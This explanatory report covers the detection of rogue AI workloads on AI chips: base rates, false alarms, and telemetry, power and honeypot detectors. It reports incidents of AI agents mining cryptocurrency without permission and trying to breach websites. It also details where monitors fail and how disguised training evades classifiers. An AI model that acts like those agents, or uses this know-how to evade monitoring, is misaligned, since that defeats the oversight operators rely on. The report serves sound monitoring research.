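# Base rates and false positives in detecting rogue AI workloads as legitimate AI compute grows

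## What a rogue workload is and how monitors look for one

A rogue workload is an AI system, or a number of copies of it, running on computing hardware without permission from the people responsible for that hardware. A workload is any task that a set of machines carries out, from rendering a film to answering a chatbot's users. Nearly all the work done on AI chips is legitimate compute, meaning that the chips' owner or operator has permitted it. Much of this work also consists of AI systems reading documents, writing code and calling other programs, so a rogue system could look ordinary beside it. Monitors are therefore looking for something very rare among a growing amount of similar work, which limits what they can conclude from an alarm. Every realistic detector flags some innocent work by mistake, and those mistakes matter more when rogue workloads are rarer.

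METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines a "rogue deployment" in its May report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), as a set of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) "running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected these limits to weaken within months.

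Both definitions depend on permission, which can be partial. In the ROME incident, an AI agent that was authorized to run on its developer's chips began using them to mine cryptocurrency without permission.

### Undeclared training and stolen machines

Undeclared training by a human operator can set off the same alarms. A company or government trains a model that it had agreed not to train, or one that it was required to report but did not. The people running the job know about it but have not told a regulator, a treaty partner or the firm that rents out the chips. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, consider both a tenant who disguises training as other work to deceive a cloud provider and an owner who hides it from an outside regulator.

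Much of the detector research of 2026 addresses this case. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) sets up a typical test, which distinguishes a facility running its declared work from one where the operator has replaced that work with a training run. The test does not cover an AI system acting on its own.

The other source of confusion is criminals' use of hijacked cloud accounts. They get hold of a company's access keys, run language models at its expense and often resell the access. Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), by investigators at Google's security firm Mandiant, describes this trade. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day, with totals at some victims reaching $1 million before anyone cut off the access. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking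 up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes one case of more than 500,000 requests to a model in under eight hours. Several victims had never switched on the AI services that the intruders were using.

A thief who runs an AI model on stolen compute can leave an administrator with a bill for large-scale, unpermitted AI work, and a rogue workload might do the same. The thief's model even fits the literal definition of a rogue workload. But a person chose to run that model, profits from it and can go to prison for it. The term is more useful if it covers only AI systems that no such person directs.

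An alarm that exposes a thief counts as a success for a security team but as a false alarm, though a useful one, for someone looking for rogue AI systems. Mandiant dealt with several such thefts in 2026 alone, in finance, retail, technology and transport, so a thief is probably the better first guess when a bill jumps overnight.

### What a monitor can see, and who holds the records

| Record | What it contains | Who usually holds it |
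|---|---|---|
| Accounts and billing | Customer's name and payment details, hardware ordered, hours of use | Cloud provider; an AI company for its own staff and jobs |
| Network traffic | Volume of data moving between machines and to the outside | Cloud provider or data-centre operator; an inspector who has installed a tap |
| Chip counters | Activity, memory use, power draw and temperature of each chip | Whoever controls the software on the machine, usually the AI company or its cloud provider |
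| Facility power | Electricity entering a rack, a building or a site | Data-centre operator; electricity utility; an inspector who has installed a meter |

Engineers call routine measurements of hardware or networks telemetry, which covers every row of the table except accounts and billing. Rahman and Tajdari use nine counters, read once a second: how busy the chip is, how busy its memory is, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in and out. Every Nvidia graphics processor from the Pascal generation onwards has these counters, and reading them does not noticeably slow the chip. They do not show the code, the data or the model. That is good for customers' privacy, but a monitor has to infer what a program is doing from these readings.

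Cloud providers already collect much of this for billing and maintenance, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which drew on interviews with six providers. A customer may get past an identity check with a false name or a borrowed credit card, but the hours of hardware use on the bill are very hard to alter. By design, providers normally cannot inspect the code and data inside a customer's job. An AI company can inspect both for its own jobs, so it has a fuller view of them than any outsider.

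An outside inspector sees less but has to trust fewer people. Kimpson and colleagues point out that on-chip logs, network taps and staff interviews all depend on the operator's hardware or personnel, while a power meter clamped to an input cable does not. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, also argue against relying on chip counters alone, because the operator's software reads them and could report false values. They propose putting the auditor's own probe on the chip's power supply, which requires physical access to the machine and probably a continuous presence on site. Governments may object to that, although seven of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare in *How to Catch a GPU* include on-site inspectors, and four include some form of off-chip verification.

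These worries about trust come from undeclared training, where the operator is the suspect. A company looking for a rogue workload on its own chips has no obvious motive to falsify the counter readings, so they deserve more confidence, provided that the rogue system cannot alter them.

All four kinds of record are easiest to use on hardware that somebody already knows about. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) uses two terms from arms control to separate known hardware from unknown. Completeness means accounting for every chip that could train a model, and correctness means confirming that the known chips are doing what their owners declared. A rogue workload on its developer's own cluster is a problem of correctness, and the company may well hold some trace of it. If nobody has declared the chips, the problem is completeness, and the most useful records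 may belong to an electricity utility. About 85% of commercial meters in the United States are smart meters that record use hourly or every 15 minutes.

### From a measurement to an alarm

The two kinds of AI work that matter most to a monitor are training and inference. In training, a program works through a large body of data and, after each batch, adjusts the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference is the use of a trained model to produce answers without changing its weights.

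Training and inference leave different physical traces. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much calculation as running the data through the model, so Rahman and Tajdari estimate that training on a given amount of text uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on it. In a large training run, the chips also calculate hard, then pause to exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second. Kimpson and colleagues expect the cycle to show up as a regular rise and fall at the building's power meter. Inference has no such regular cycle because requests to a working model come and go.

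An AI agent does inference when it carries out tasks. A detector that recognises training would therefore pick out a rogue system that was training a successor, but recognising training would not be enough to pick out rogue copies that were only running. Those copies would look like the permitted inference around them.

Monitors can decide which workloads to treat as suspicious in three broad ways. Pattern matching compares new telemetry with recordings of the kind of work the monitor is meant to find. Anomaly detection flags whatever departs from a learned model of normal activity. Allow-listing registers permitted workloads in advance and treats everything else as suspect.

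Pattern matching usually relies on a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort cases into categories. Heim and colleagues sketch how a cloud provider might build and use one. The provider runs or simulates known workloads on each large hardware configuration it offers, then trains the classifier on the labelled telemetry. When a customer later requests such a configuration, the provider checks the customer's identity and asks them to declare the intended use. It then checks that declaration by running the classifier on the actual telemetry, and staff follow up where the classifier's confidence is low. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) listed workload classification among the field's unsolved problems, and several groups published measured error rates in 2026.

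A classifier typically produces a score, say between 0 and 1, for how strongly a case resembles the target. The threshold is the score at which the monitor raises an alarm. Thresholds do not require machine learning, or even a computer. In an example from Parshall, Sacramento's municipal utility identified customers whose average load exceeded 3.8 kilowatts and gave police lists of them for follow-up.

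### The four outcomes of a test

Suppose a provider checks 1,000 jobs, of which 100 are rogue. The counts are invented, and the share of rogue jobs is unrealistically high, to keep the arithmetic easy. Each job is either rogue or innocent, and the detector either raises an alarm or does not, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue jobs | 90 caught | 10 missed | 100 |
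| Innocent jobs | 45 false alarms | 855 correctly passed | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all checked cases that are rogue, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of rogue cases that the detector flags, 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags, 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are rogue, 90 out of 135, or about 67%.

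The false-positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent jobs that trigger an alarm, which in this example is 45 of 900, or 5%. The share of alarms that are false is 45 of 135, or 33%, so the detector's precision is 67%. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate describe how the detector treats each kind of job, while precision also depends on how many jobs of each kind there were.

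Heim and colleagues thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high for real use, because wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator could have serious consequences.

The provider can reduce false alarms by raising the detector's threshold, but the detector will then miss more rogue jobs. Suppose the table reflects a threshold of 0.5. At 0.8, the detector might flag only 9 innocent jobs instead of 45, raising precision to 89%, but it might also catch only 70 of the 100 rogue jobs. At 0.2, it might catch 98 rogue jobs but also flag 180 innocent ones, lowering precision to 35%. The trade-off exists because some innocent jobs look more suspicious than some rogue ones, so no threshold separates the two groups perfectly.

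Where to set the threshold depends on who is harmed by each kind of mistake. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to prefer a low threshold, to catch every run even if more innocent work is flagged, while a cloud provider would likely set a higher one to avoid flagging paying customers. Both could use the same classifier on the same telemetry. Reducing both misses and false alarms requires a better classifier or better measurements.

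## Why a good detector can raise mostly false alarms

The detector in the last example caught 90% of rogue jobs and flagged 5% of legitimate ones, and two-thirds of its alarms were correct. That precision depended on an unrealistically high share of rogue jobs, one in ten. Suppose the provider runs the same detector, at the same threshold, on a million jobs of which 100 are rogue.

The same detector still catches 90 of the 100 rogue jobs. But there are now 999,900 innocent jobs, and it flags 5% of them, or 49,995. The provider gets 50,085 alarms, of which 90 are correct, so precision has dropped from 67% to 0.18%.

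### Bayes' rule, with counts and with odds

This calculation is an instance of Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that tells us how far to revise a belief when new evidence arrives. Write *b* for the base rate, *s* for sensitivity and *f* for the false-positive rate. Of all the cases checked, a share *b* × *s* are rogue and flagged, and a share (1 − *b*) × *f* are innocent and flagged. Precision is the rogue part of that total:

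precision = (*b* × *s*) / (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The same rule is easier to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is not. A base rate of 1 in 10 is odds of 1 to 9. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × *s* / *f*

Statisticians call *s* / *f* the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often the alarm sounds for a rogue case as for an innocent one. Here it is 90% divided by 5%, or 18. With one rogue job in ten, odds of 1 to 9 become 18 to 9, or 2 to 1, which is the 67% from before. With 100 rogue jobs in a million, odds of 1 to 9,999 become 18 to 9,999, or about 1 to 556. The alarm is equally good evidence in both settings because it multiplies the odds by 18 each time, but in the second setting the odds start so low that they are still very low afterward.

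An alarm is as likely to be right as wrong when the likelihood ratio equals the odds against a rogue case. For rare events, this happens when the false-positive rate is about *b* × *s*, the base rate times the sensitivity. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and 90% sensitivity, that rate is about 9 in 100,000. The example detector's false-positive rate of 5% is more than 500 times as high.

Improving sensitivity does little to close that gap, because even 100% sensitivity would raise the likelihood ratio only from 18 to 20. Halving the false-positive rate would double the ratio to 36, and halving it again would raise the ratio to 72.

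### Axelsson's argument

Computer security researchers faced this problem a generation ago in intrusion detection, where software searches a computer's logs for signs of a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that the false-positive rate, rather than the ability to recognise intruders, limits what such software can do.

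Axelsson begins with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they focus on the test's accuracy and overlook how rare the disease is. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy.

He then imagines a small site with a few dozen workstations, a couple of dozen users and one security officer who has other duties. The machines write about a million audit records a day, each one a log entry for something a user or program did. Axelsson assumes one or two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving about ten records, a figure he bases on an earlier study of the traces intruders leave. With two intrusions a day, 20 records in a million come from intrusions, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. He treats every ten records as one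 event, so the detector judges 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions.

Suppose the detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags 1 innocent event in 100,000. It then raises one false alarm and two real ones a day, so precision is 66%. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, precision falls only to 58%. But if it catches every intrusion and wrongly flags 1 innocent event in 1,000, it raises 100 false alarms a day and precision falls to about 2%. At that point, Axelsson writes, "no one will care less when the alarm goes off".

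Axelsson calls the false-positive rate the limiting factor because innocent events make up 99,998 of every 100,000. A tiny change in how the detector treats them outweighs a big change in how it treats the two intrusions. A rate of 1 in 1,000 sounds low because it compares false alarms with all innocent events. In the longer 2000 version of his paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson recommends comparing false alarms with the number of intrusions one expects to find.

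In the longer version, Axelsson also checked published detectors against a target of 70% sensitivity with 1 false alarm per 100,000 events. All the anomaly detectors had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. A few of the other detectors came close to the target, though Axelsson doubted that their results would hold up on real networks. Two decades later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that most machine-learning intrusion detectors still raised around 1 false alarm per 100 innocent events, and only rare exceptions reached 1 in 1,000.

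People who know the arithmetic still overlook it. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a classifier for attackers who use a computer's own legitimate tools, a problem close to detecting a rogue AI system among permitted ones. The team got far more false positives than they had expected and only later traced the excess to the base rate. They accepted the false positives, reasoning that a stricter threshold would miss real attacks and that human analysts could sift the alarms.

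Axelsson's conclusion depends on probabilities that he describes as subjective. It also depends on his choice to count ten records as one event, and a different unit would give different numbers. Monitoring AI chips involves the same choice, because a monitor could classify each chip, job, customer or five-minute window.

### The same arithmetic on AI chips

Rahman and Tajdari report a sensitivity of 98.9% and a false-positive rate of 3.06% for their telemetry classifier, which detects training, so its likelihood ratio is about 32. Applying these figures to a search for rogue workloads means making two generous assumptions: that the classifier detects rogue workloads just as well, and that nobody is running permitted training on the same chips, because the classifier would flag that too.

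| Base rate | Rogue cases flagged, per million checked | Innocent cases flagged, per million checked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,890 | 30,294 | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 989 | 30,569 | 3.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 30,597 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 30,600 | 0.03% |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 30,600 | 0.003% |

The number of false alarms barely changes from the top row to the bottom, because nearly all cases in every row are innocent. Precision falls because each row has fewer rogue cases to catch.

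Even a much better detector raises mostly false alarms when prohibited work is rare enough. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip and flagged departures from the work its operator had declared. The check caught at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training. Its false-positive rate was 0.6% while the chip was generating text and 0.1% while it was idle, which gives likelihood ratios of about 170 and 1,000. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, about half of alarms are correct at the higher ratio, as the rule of thumb predicts. At 1 in 10,000, precision is about 1.6% at the lower ratio and 9% at the higher one, and at 1 in a million it is 0.1% at best. A likelihood ratio 30 times that of the telemetry classifier therefore offsets only a 30-fold drop in the base rate,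 or about one and a half rows of the table.

The telemetry classifier is still a good way to decide where to look first, although a single alarm is very poor grounds for shutting down a customer. In the row for 1 in 10,000, the flagged cases are about 3% of the total and include 99 of the 100 rogue ones. A case that the classifier passes has roughly a 1 in 880,000 chance of being rogue.

### Why precision on a test set does not carry over

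Rahman and Tajdari also report a precision of 97.4%, which differs from the table because 867 of their 1,404 recorded runs, or 62%, were training. Multiplying odds of 867 to 537 by the likelihood ratio of 32 gives about 52 to 1, or 98%, close to the reported figure. Their test set is reasonable, because measuring sensitivity takes many examples of the target, but the resulting precision applies only to that mix of runs. On a fleet where 1 case in 10,000 is rogue, the same classifier's precision is 0.3%.

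It is rare to be able to watch this happen in real data, since in the field nobody knows which alarms are false. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, found a case where they could check. Their detector scanned the price of a stock-market future for sudden moves, as a way of finding the moments when US authorities had released major economic news. Official records showed which detections were real. The researchers ran the detector on three sets of candidate dates:

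| Candidate dates | Share with a real announcement | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| The Federal Reserve's published meeting calendar | 100% | 100% |
| First Friday of each month | 82% | 91% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of each month | 10.5% | 18% |

Bayes' rule predicted 17.7% precision on the third set of dates, and the measured figure was 18.3%. Averaging the first two results would have given an estimate of 95.5%. The detector had a very poor false-positive rate of 36%, but no test on the Federal Reserve's calendar could have revealed it, because that calendar contained no dates that the detector could flag by mistake.

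Huang and colleagues conclude that sensitivity and the false-positive rate transfer from one population to another, while precision does not. This is true by definition, but sensitivity varied in their own data. The detector caught 90% of announcements on the Federal Reserve's dates but only about two-thirds in the other two sets, which covered different kinds of news. A workload detector's performance could also change if the innocent jobs in a real fleet are more unusual than those in the laboratory, so both sensitivity and the false-positive rate need to be checked on the real fleet.

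The base rate can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble of several. The ensemble's false-positive rate was 9.4 times higher. If 1 image in 100 is synthetic, 57% of the single detector's alarms are correct, compared with 13% of the ensemble's, although the study's main results suggested that the ensemble was better.

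Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, reviewed 30 papers from leading conferences and judged that 10% committed the base-rate fallacy outright. When the papers' authors were surveyed, 77% of the 49 who responded agreed that the fallacy occurs frequently in security papers. Arp and colleagues recommend reporting precision, but warn that it also misleads when attacks are overrepresented in the test set.

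### Nobody knows the base rate

All of these calculations require a base rate, and no one has measured one for rogue workloads. A reader could therefore object that the numbers in the table are made up.

There is some evidence, mostly from incidents. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, writes that AI systems have already broken into other people's computers and out of the environments meant to contain them, but that full escape remained hypothetical as of October. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) cites a New York Times count of at least four further incidents that year in which OpenAI's agents, without being told to, hacked or tried to break into government and university websites. In the headline incident, someone had asked the agent for simple data retrieval. The agent was apparently running with permission when it tried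 to breach the site, so it would count as a rogue workload only if it had then run on a machine it had broken into.

Other reports blur the line between rogue AI and crime. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, describes a malicious agent that recruits other AI agents to mine cryptocurrency. The headline calls the agent rogue, but a person usually collects the money from such mining. The security company Zenity recorded nearly 10,000 attack attempts on decoy AI servers it ran. According to Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction*, some intruders were using hijacked AI services to run their own autonomous attack agents.

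A list of incidents cannot give a base rate anyway. It leaves out whatever nobody noticed, and it has no denominator.

The closest thing to a count with a denominator comes from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the offensive abilities of AI. It runs a honeypot, a decoy server that looks easy to break into and has no real users. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes how Palisade separates AI agents from the ordinary bots and occasional humans that attack any exposed server. The decoy hides instructions in the text it shows intruders, such as a request to run an odd command. A simple bot cannot follow the request, so an intruder that complies is either an AI agent or a human. The researchers tell these two apart by the speed of the reply, since their own test agents usually answered within 1.7 seconds and a person needs longer to read and type.

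In about three months, the decoy, spread over ten internet addresses, logged 8,130,731 attempts and 8 potential AI agents, meaning intruders that had followed the hidden instructions. By December 2025, the dashboard of Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* showed 16.6 million attempts and 14 potential agents, 3 of which were confirmed by also passing the speed test. By early 2026, the latest date with figures, there had been more than 21 million attempts, but still only 14 potential and 3 confirmed agents (Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2026). That is about 1 potential agent per 1.5 million attempts and 1 confirmed agent per 7 million.

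Putting those ratios directly into the table would be a mistake. They are shares of login attempts, and a single address made 156,368 of the attempts, so the share of attackers that are AI agents must be higher. The 14 potential agents are also attempts, and they came from seven addresses. The decoy attracts mostly opportunistic scanning of low-value targets, and the latest count predates most of 2026. Most importantly, an AI agent that attacks a server may well be following a human criminal's orders. The honeypot therefore measures something related to rogue workloads, but on a different scale.

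The honeypot also has a base-rate problem. Across 21 million attempts, a false-positive rate of one in a million would produce 21 mistaken detections, more than the 14 detections it has made. Reworr and Volkov describe one flagged session with gaps of over ten seconds between commands, and suspect that a human was following the instructions. The 3 confirmed cases deserve more trust because they passed a second, different test.

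A monitor can judge whether most alarms are false without knowing the exact base rate. With a likelihood ratio of 32, an alarm is equally likely to be true or false if about 1 workload in 33 is rogue. Nothing in the incident reports or the honeypot data suggests that rogue workloads are that common on the world's AI chips. Whether the true figure is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, most of that detector's alarms will be false. With Kimpson's best ratio, about 1,000, the threshold falls to about 1 in 1,000, and a monitor watching a small, poorly secured group of machines might have to consider more carefully whether rogue workloads there are rarer than that.

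Someone unsure which of several base rates is right should average them, weighted by how plausible each one is, before calculating precision. Suppose there is a 10% chance that 1 workload in 1,000 is rogue and a 90% chance that only 1 in a million is. The average is about 1 in 10,000, and almost all of it comes from the less likely, higher rate. So someone who thinks rogue workloads are probably very rare, but isn't certain, should use a higher base rate than their best guess.

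A monitor also can't tell from the number of alarms whether any workloads are rogue. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier flags 3.07% of the fleet if 1 workload in 10,000 is rogue, and 3.06% if none is. To distinguish these cases, the monitor would have to know the false-positive rate to within a hundredth of a percentage point, and a test on 537 runs of legitimate workloads is far too small to measure it that precisely.

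### The base rate is different for different sites

A more practical objection is that investigators don't treat every chip alike. Suppose an employee reports that something odd is running in one data centre, and past experience suggests that about 1 in 20 such reports is true. The odds before the alarm are then 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 9,999. If the classifier flags the suspicious job, the odds rise to 32 to 19, which is a 63% probability that the job is rogue. Without the report, the probability after the same alarm would be 0.3%.

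This objection is correct, and it follows from Bayes' rule. The same effect appears in Huang and colleagues' study, where the detector's precision was 18% on ordinary business days and 100% when somebody already knew which days to check.

An earlier alarm can raise the odds that a job is rogue, just as a tip can. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose placing decoys where a self-sustaining AI system would look for resources, around clusters of AI chips, stores of cloud passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. They also propose leaving out fake files that resemble a model's weights. Nobody has a legitimate reason to touch a decoy, so they expect almost no false positives. Suppose, with invented figures, that only 10% of rogue workloads ever open the fake file, but only 1 innocent job in 100,000 does, through a bug or a careless backup. The likelihood ratio is 10,000. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000,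 that one alarm brings the odds that the job is rogue to about even, although the decoy misses nine rogue workloads out of ten. If the telemetry classifier then flags the same job, the odds rise to about 32 to 1.

That calculation is too optimistic for detecting rogue AI, because a thief who had broken into the cluster would also open the fake file. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe distinguishing an autonomous agent under human control from one outside it as an unsolved problem. An opened decoy is therefore strong evidence of an intruder, but much weaker evidence about who or what the intruder is.

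Multiplying likelihood ratios also assumes that innocent jobs that trip one detector are no more likely than other innocent jobs to trip the next. That assumption often fails. An unusual but permitted job may use both power and memory in odd ways, so two detectors that read the same chip's counters can both flag it by mistake. Similarly, if the employee became suspicious because of the same power spike that set off the classifier, the investigator should count the tip and the alarm as one piece of evidence.

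The 1 in 20 figure also needs evidence, ideally a record of how earlier reports turned out, because tip lines produce false alarms too. A tip about one data centre does not help find a rogue workload in another, where the odds before an alarm are still the fleet-wide odds.

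## How accurately workloads can be told apart today

For most chips there is no tip and no opened decoy, so the likelihood ratio has to come from the detector alone. In 2024, Heim and colleagues worried that even a 5% error rate might be too high. Published workload classifiers were then getting about 95% of cases right, but researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves, and nobody was trying to fool the classifier. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that still no one had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion.

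Between June and October, three studies distinguished AI training from other workloads. One used the counters on the chip, one used the current flowing into a single chip, and one used a simulated power meter for a whole building.

### Chip counters on nine kinds of hardware

Rahman and Tajdari recorded their 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop card to the B200 used in data centres. Of the 867 training runs, 421 were disguised as something else. Another 352 runs were inference, including chatbots, speech recognition and image generation. The remaining 185 covered physics simulations, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips.

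They cut each recording into 30-second windows and reduced each window to 166 numbers, such as the average power draw, how regularly it rose and fell, and how quickly memory filled up. The classifier is a random forest, in which several hundred decision trees vote on the answer. They divided the runs into five groups, trained the classifier on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this so that each group served once as the test group. All the windows from one run stayed in the same group, so the classifier was never tested on a run it had been trained on. It was 98.2% accurate, with the 98.9% sensitivity and 3.06% false-positive rate that give the likelihood ratio of 32.

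The classifier scored almost perfectly on other tests in the same paper. Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight chip models and tested it on the ninth, leaving out each model in turn. It scored 100% for eight of the nine and above 99% for the B200. It also scored 100% on undisguised runs from chip models it had been trained on. These tests show that the classifier works on new hardware, but not that it works on new software, because the left-out chip was running many of the same programs as the chips used for training.

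A cloud provider has the opposite problem. It knows which chips it owns and can record examples on all of them, but its customers keep bringing programs it has never seen. The closest test to that situation left out one ordinary program at a time, and average accuracy was 97.6%. This is probably optimistic, because the missing program still came from the researchers' own collection. Rahman and Tajdari list important kinds of work they did not record, including data processing, predictive analytics and inference services with many simultaneous users, the last of which is a large part of the legitimate work on AI chips.

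The average false-positive rate also doesn't show how the errors are distributed across programs. The 537 non-training runs came from fewer than 60 programs, most of them run several times. A rate of 3% could mean that the classifier flags every program 3% of the time, or that it flags one or two programs nearly always and the others never. In the second case, a customer running one of the flagged programs would keep being flagged, and repeating the test would not clear them.

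### What a few hundred traces can prove

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 ordinary traces, each five seconds long, at about ten million readings a second. The traces covered 17 openly available language models, each doing inference and three forms of training, and 25 small non-AI programs, such as sorting numbers or copying memory. When tested on language models it had not seen, their classifier sorted 97% of traces correctly into training, inference and non-AI work. Always guessing "training" would have scored 55%. The very fast sampling was mostly unnecessary, since accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 readings a second.

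Gargiulo and Kulp recorded inference traces only during prefill, when a language model reads the prompt. Decode, when the model generates its answer piece by piece, loads the chip very differently. The 97% therefore does not cover the step in which a chatbot or an agent writes its output.

An accuracy figure also doesn't determine a likelihood ratio. A 3% error rate on 930 traces is about 28 mistakes. If all 28 were non-training traces that the classifier called training, the false-positive rate would be 28 out of 420, or 6.7%, and the likelihood ratio would be 15. If none were, the false-positive rate in this sample would be zero and the likelihood ratio infinite.

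A detector that raises no false alarms in a test may still have a false-positive rate above zero, so the infinite likelihood ratio implied by the test isn't credible. If the true false-positive rate is *f*, the chance of no false alarms in *n* independent innocent cases is (1 − *f*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *f* gives approximately 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it means that after *n* innocent cases without a false alarm, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*.

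Gargiulo and Kulp's main classifier struggled with one disguise, so they added a rule to catch it. That rule wrongly flagged none of the 420 non-training traces, but by the rule of three, its true false-positive rate could still be 3/420, or about 0.7%. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a detector with that false-positive rate would be wrong in more than 98% of its alarms, even with perfect sensitivity. To support the false-positive rate of 9 in 100,000 at which half the alarms are correct, the researchers would need about 33,000 innocent traces with no false alarms. Recording that many five-second traces takes less than two days, but finding 33,000 independent examples of legitimate work is harder.

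The 420 traces also came from 42 workloads, each recorded ten times, so they were not independent. If the ten repeats are nearly identical, the effective sample size is closer to 42 than to 420, and the rule of three puts the upper bound on the true rate at about 7%.

Gargiulo and Kulp also point out that they chose the extra rule's threshold so that it would flag none of those traces. The zero therefore follows from that choice and is not a finding. To address this, their appendix sets the threshold on some of the recordings and counts false alarms on the rest. In that test, the rule added 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points to the false-positive rate, depending on the version of the classifier.

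The rule of three also applies to hours of monitoring. Kimpson's later check compares a chip's current with recordings of its declared work. It raised no false alarms while the chip generated text, but the test included only 0.475 hours of text generation. Three divided by 0.475 is 6.3, so the true rate could be six false alarms an hour.

### The rhythm of training at the building's meter

Kimpson and colleagues simulated a data centre's power draw because companies don't publish measurements from real ones. They generated 200 five-minute traces in which one large training run made up most of the load, and 200 in which inference replaced that run. Small training and fine-tuning jobs made up about a tenth of the AI load in both sets, so the detector had to work despite some ordinary training in the background.

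The detector looks for training's once-a-second cycle, which isn't perfectly steady. When a chip overheats or a network link gets congested, the whole run slows down for a while. A test designed for a fixed cycle rate caught 98% of perfectly steady runs, but only 23% of runs whose rate varied by a typical 0.4 cycles per second.

Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. They cut the five minutes of power data into overlapping 16-second pieces and measured how strongly the power in each piece varied at every frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. They then looked for the path that followed the strongest frequency from piece to piece, with a penalty for each jump between frequencies. A training run leaves a strong path whose frequency changes slowly, while inference leaves scattered bursts that no smooth path can follow for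 long.

This tracker detected every run at moderate wandering and 96% at the most extreme, with a false-positive rate of 1% per five-minute window. The likelihood ratio is therefore between 96 and 100. The tracker needs only a meter that reads at least twice a second and averages over no more than half a second.

The researchers chose the 1% false-positive rate and enforced it by allowing at most 2 of the 200 innocent traces to be flagged. With so few traces, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. Simulating more traces would narrow the interval but wouldn't establish whether real inference resembles simulated inference. The training half of the simulation follows published measurements, but the false-positive rate depends on the inference half, which Kimpson and colleagues built themselves and have not compared with real power traces.

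| Study | Data | One verdict covers | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Real chip counters, nine chip models | 30 seconds | 98.9% | 3.06% | 32 |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Real current, one chip | 5 seconds | At least 94% | At most 6.7% | At least 15 |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated building power | 5 minutes | 96–100% | 1%, set in advance | 96–100 |

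The middle row contains only the limits implied by 97% accuracy. The rows also can't be used to rank the detectors, because the same false-positive rate produces far more alarms when it applies to every five seconds than when it applies to every five minutes.

A classifier with false positive and false negative rates of 5%, the error level that worried Heim and colleagues, has a likelihood ratio of 19. Rahman and Tajdari's ratio of 32 is less than twice that. The larger improvements come from narrower settings, such as a simulation or a single chip running one small model, for which Kimpson's ratios are 170 and 1,000. Progress since 2024 is clearer in the range of hardware covered and in the tests against attempts to disguise workloads.

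### Disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds in which they improved the disguises and the classifier in turn, ending with 20 families of disguise. Once the classifier had been trained on examples of a disguise, it caught every later case. It caught 92% on average from families it had not been trained on. The two hardest families came from the final round, in which the designer could inspect an earlier version of the classifier. The classifier caught 87% of one and 43% of the other. Training spread over several chips was much harder to hide, and the classifier caught at least 99.6% of it.

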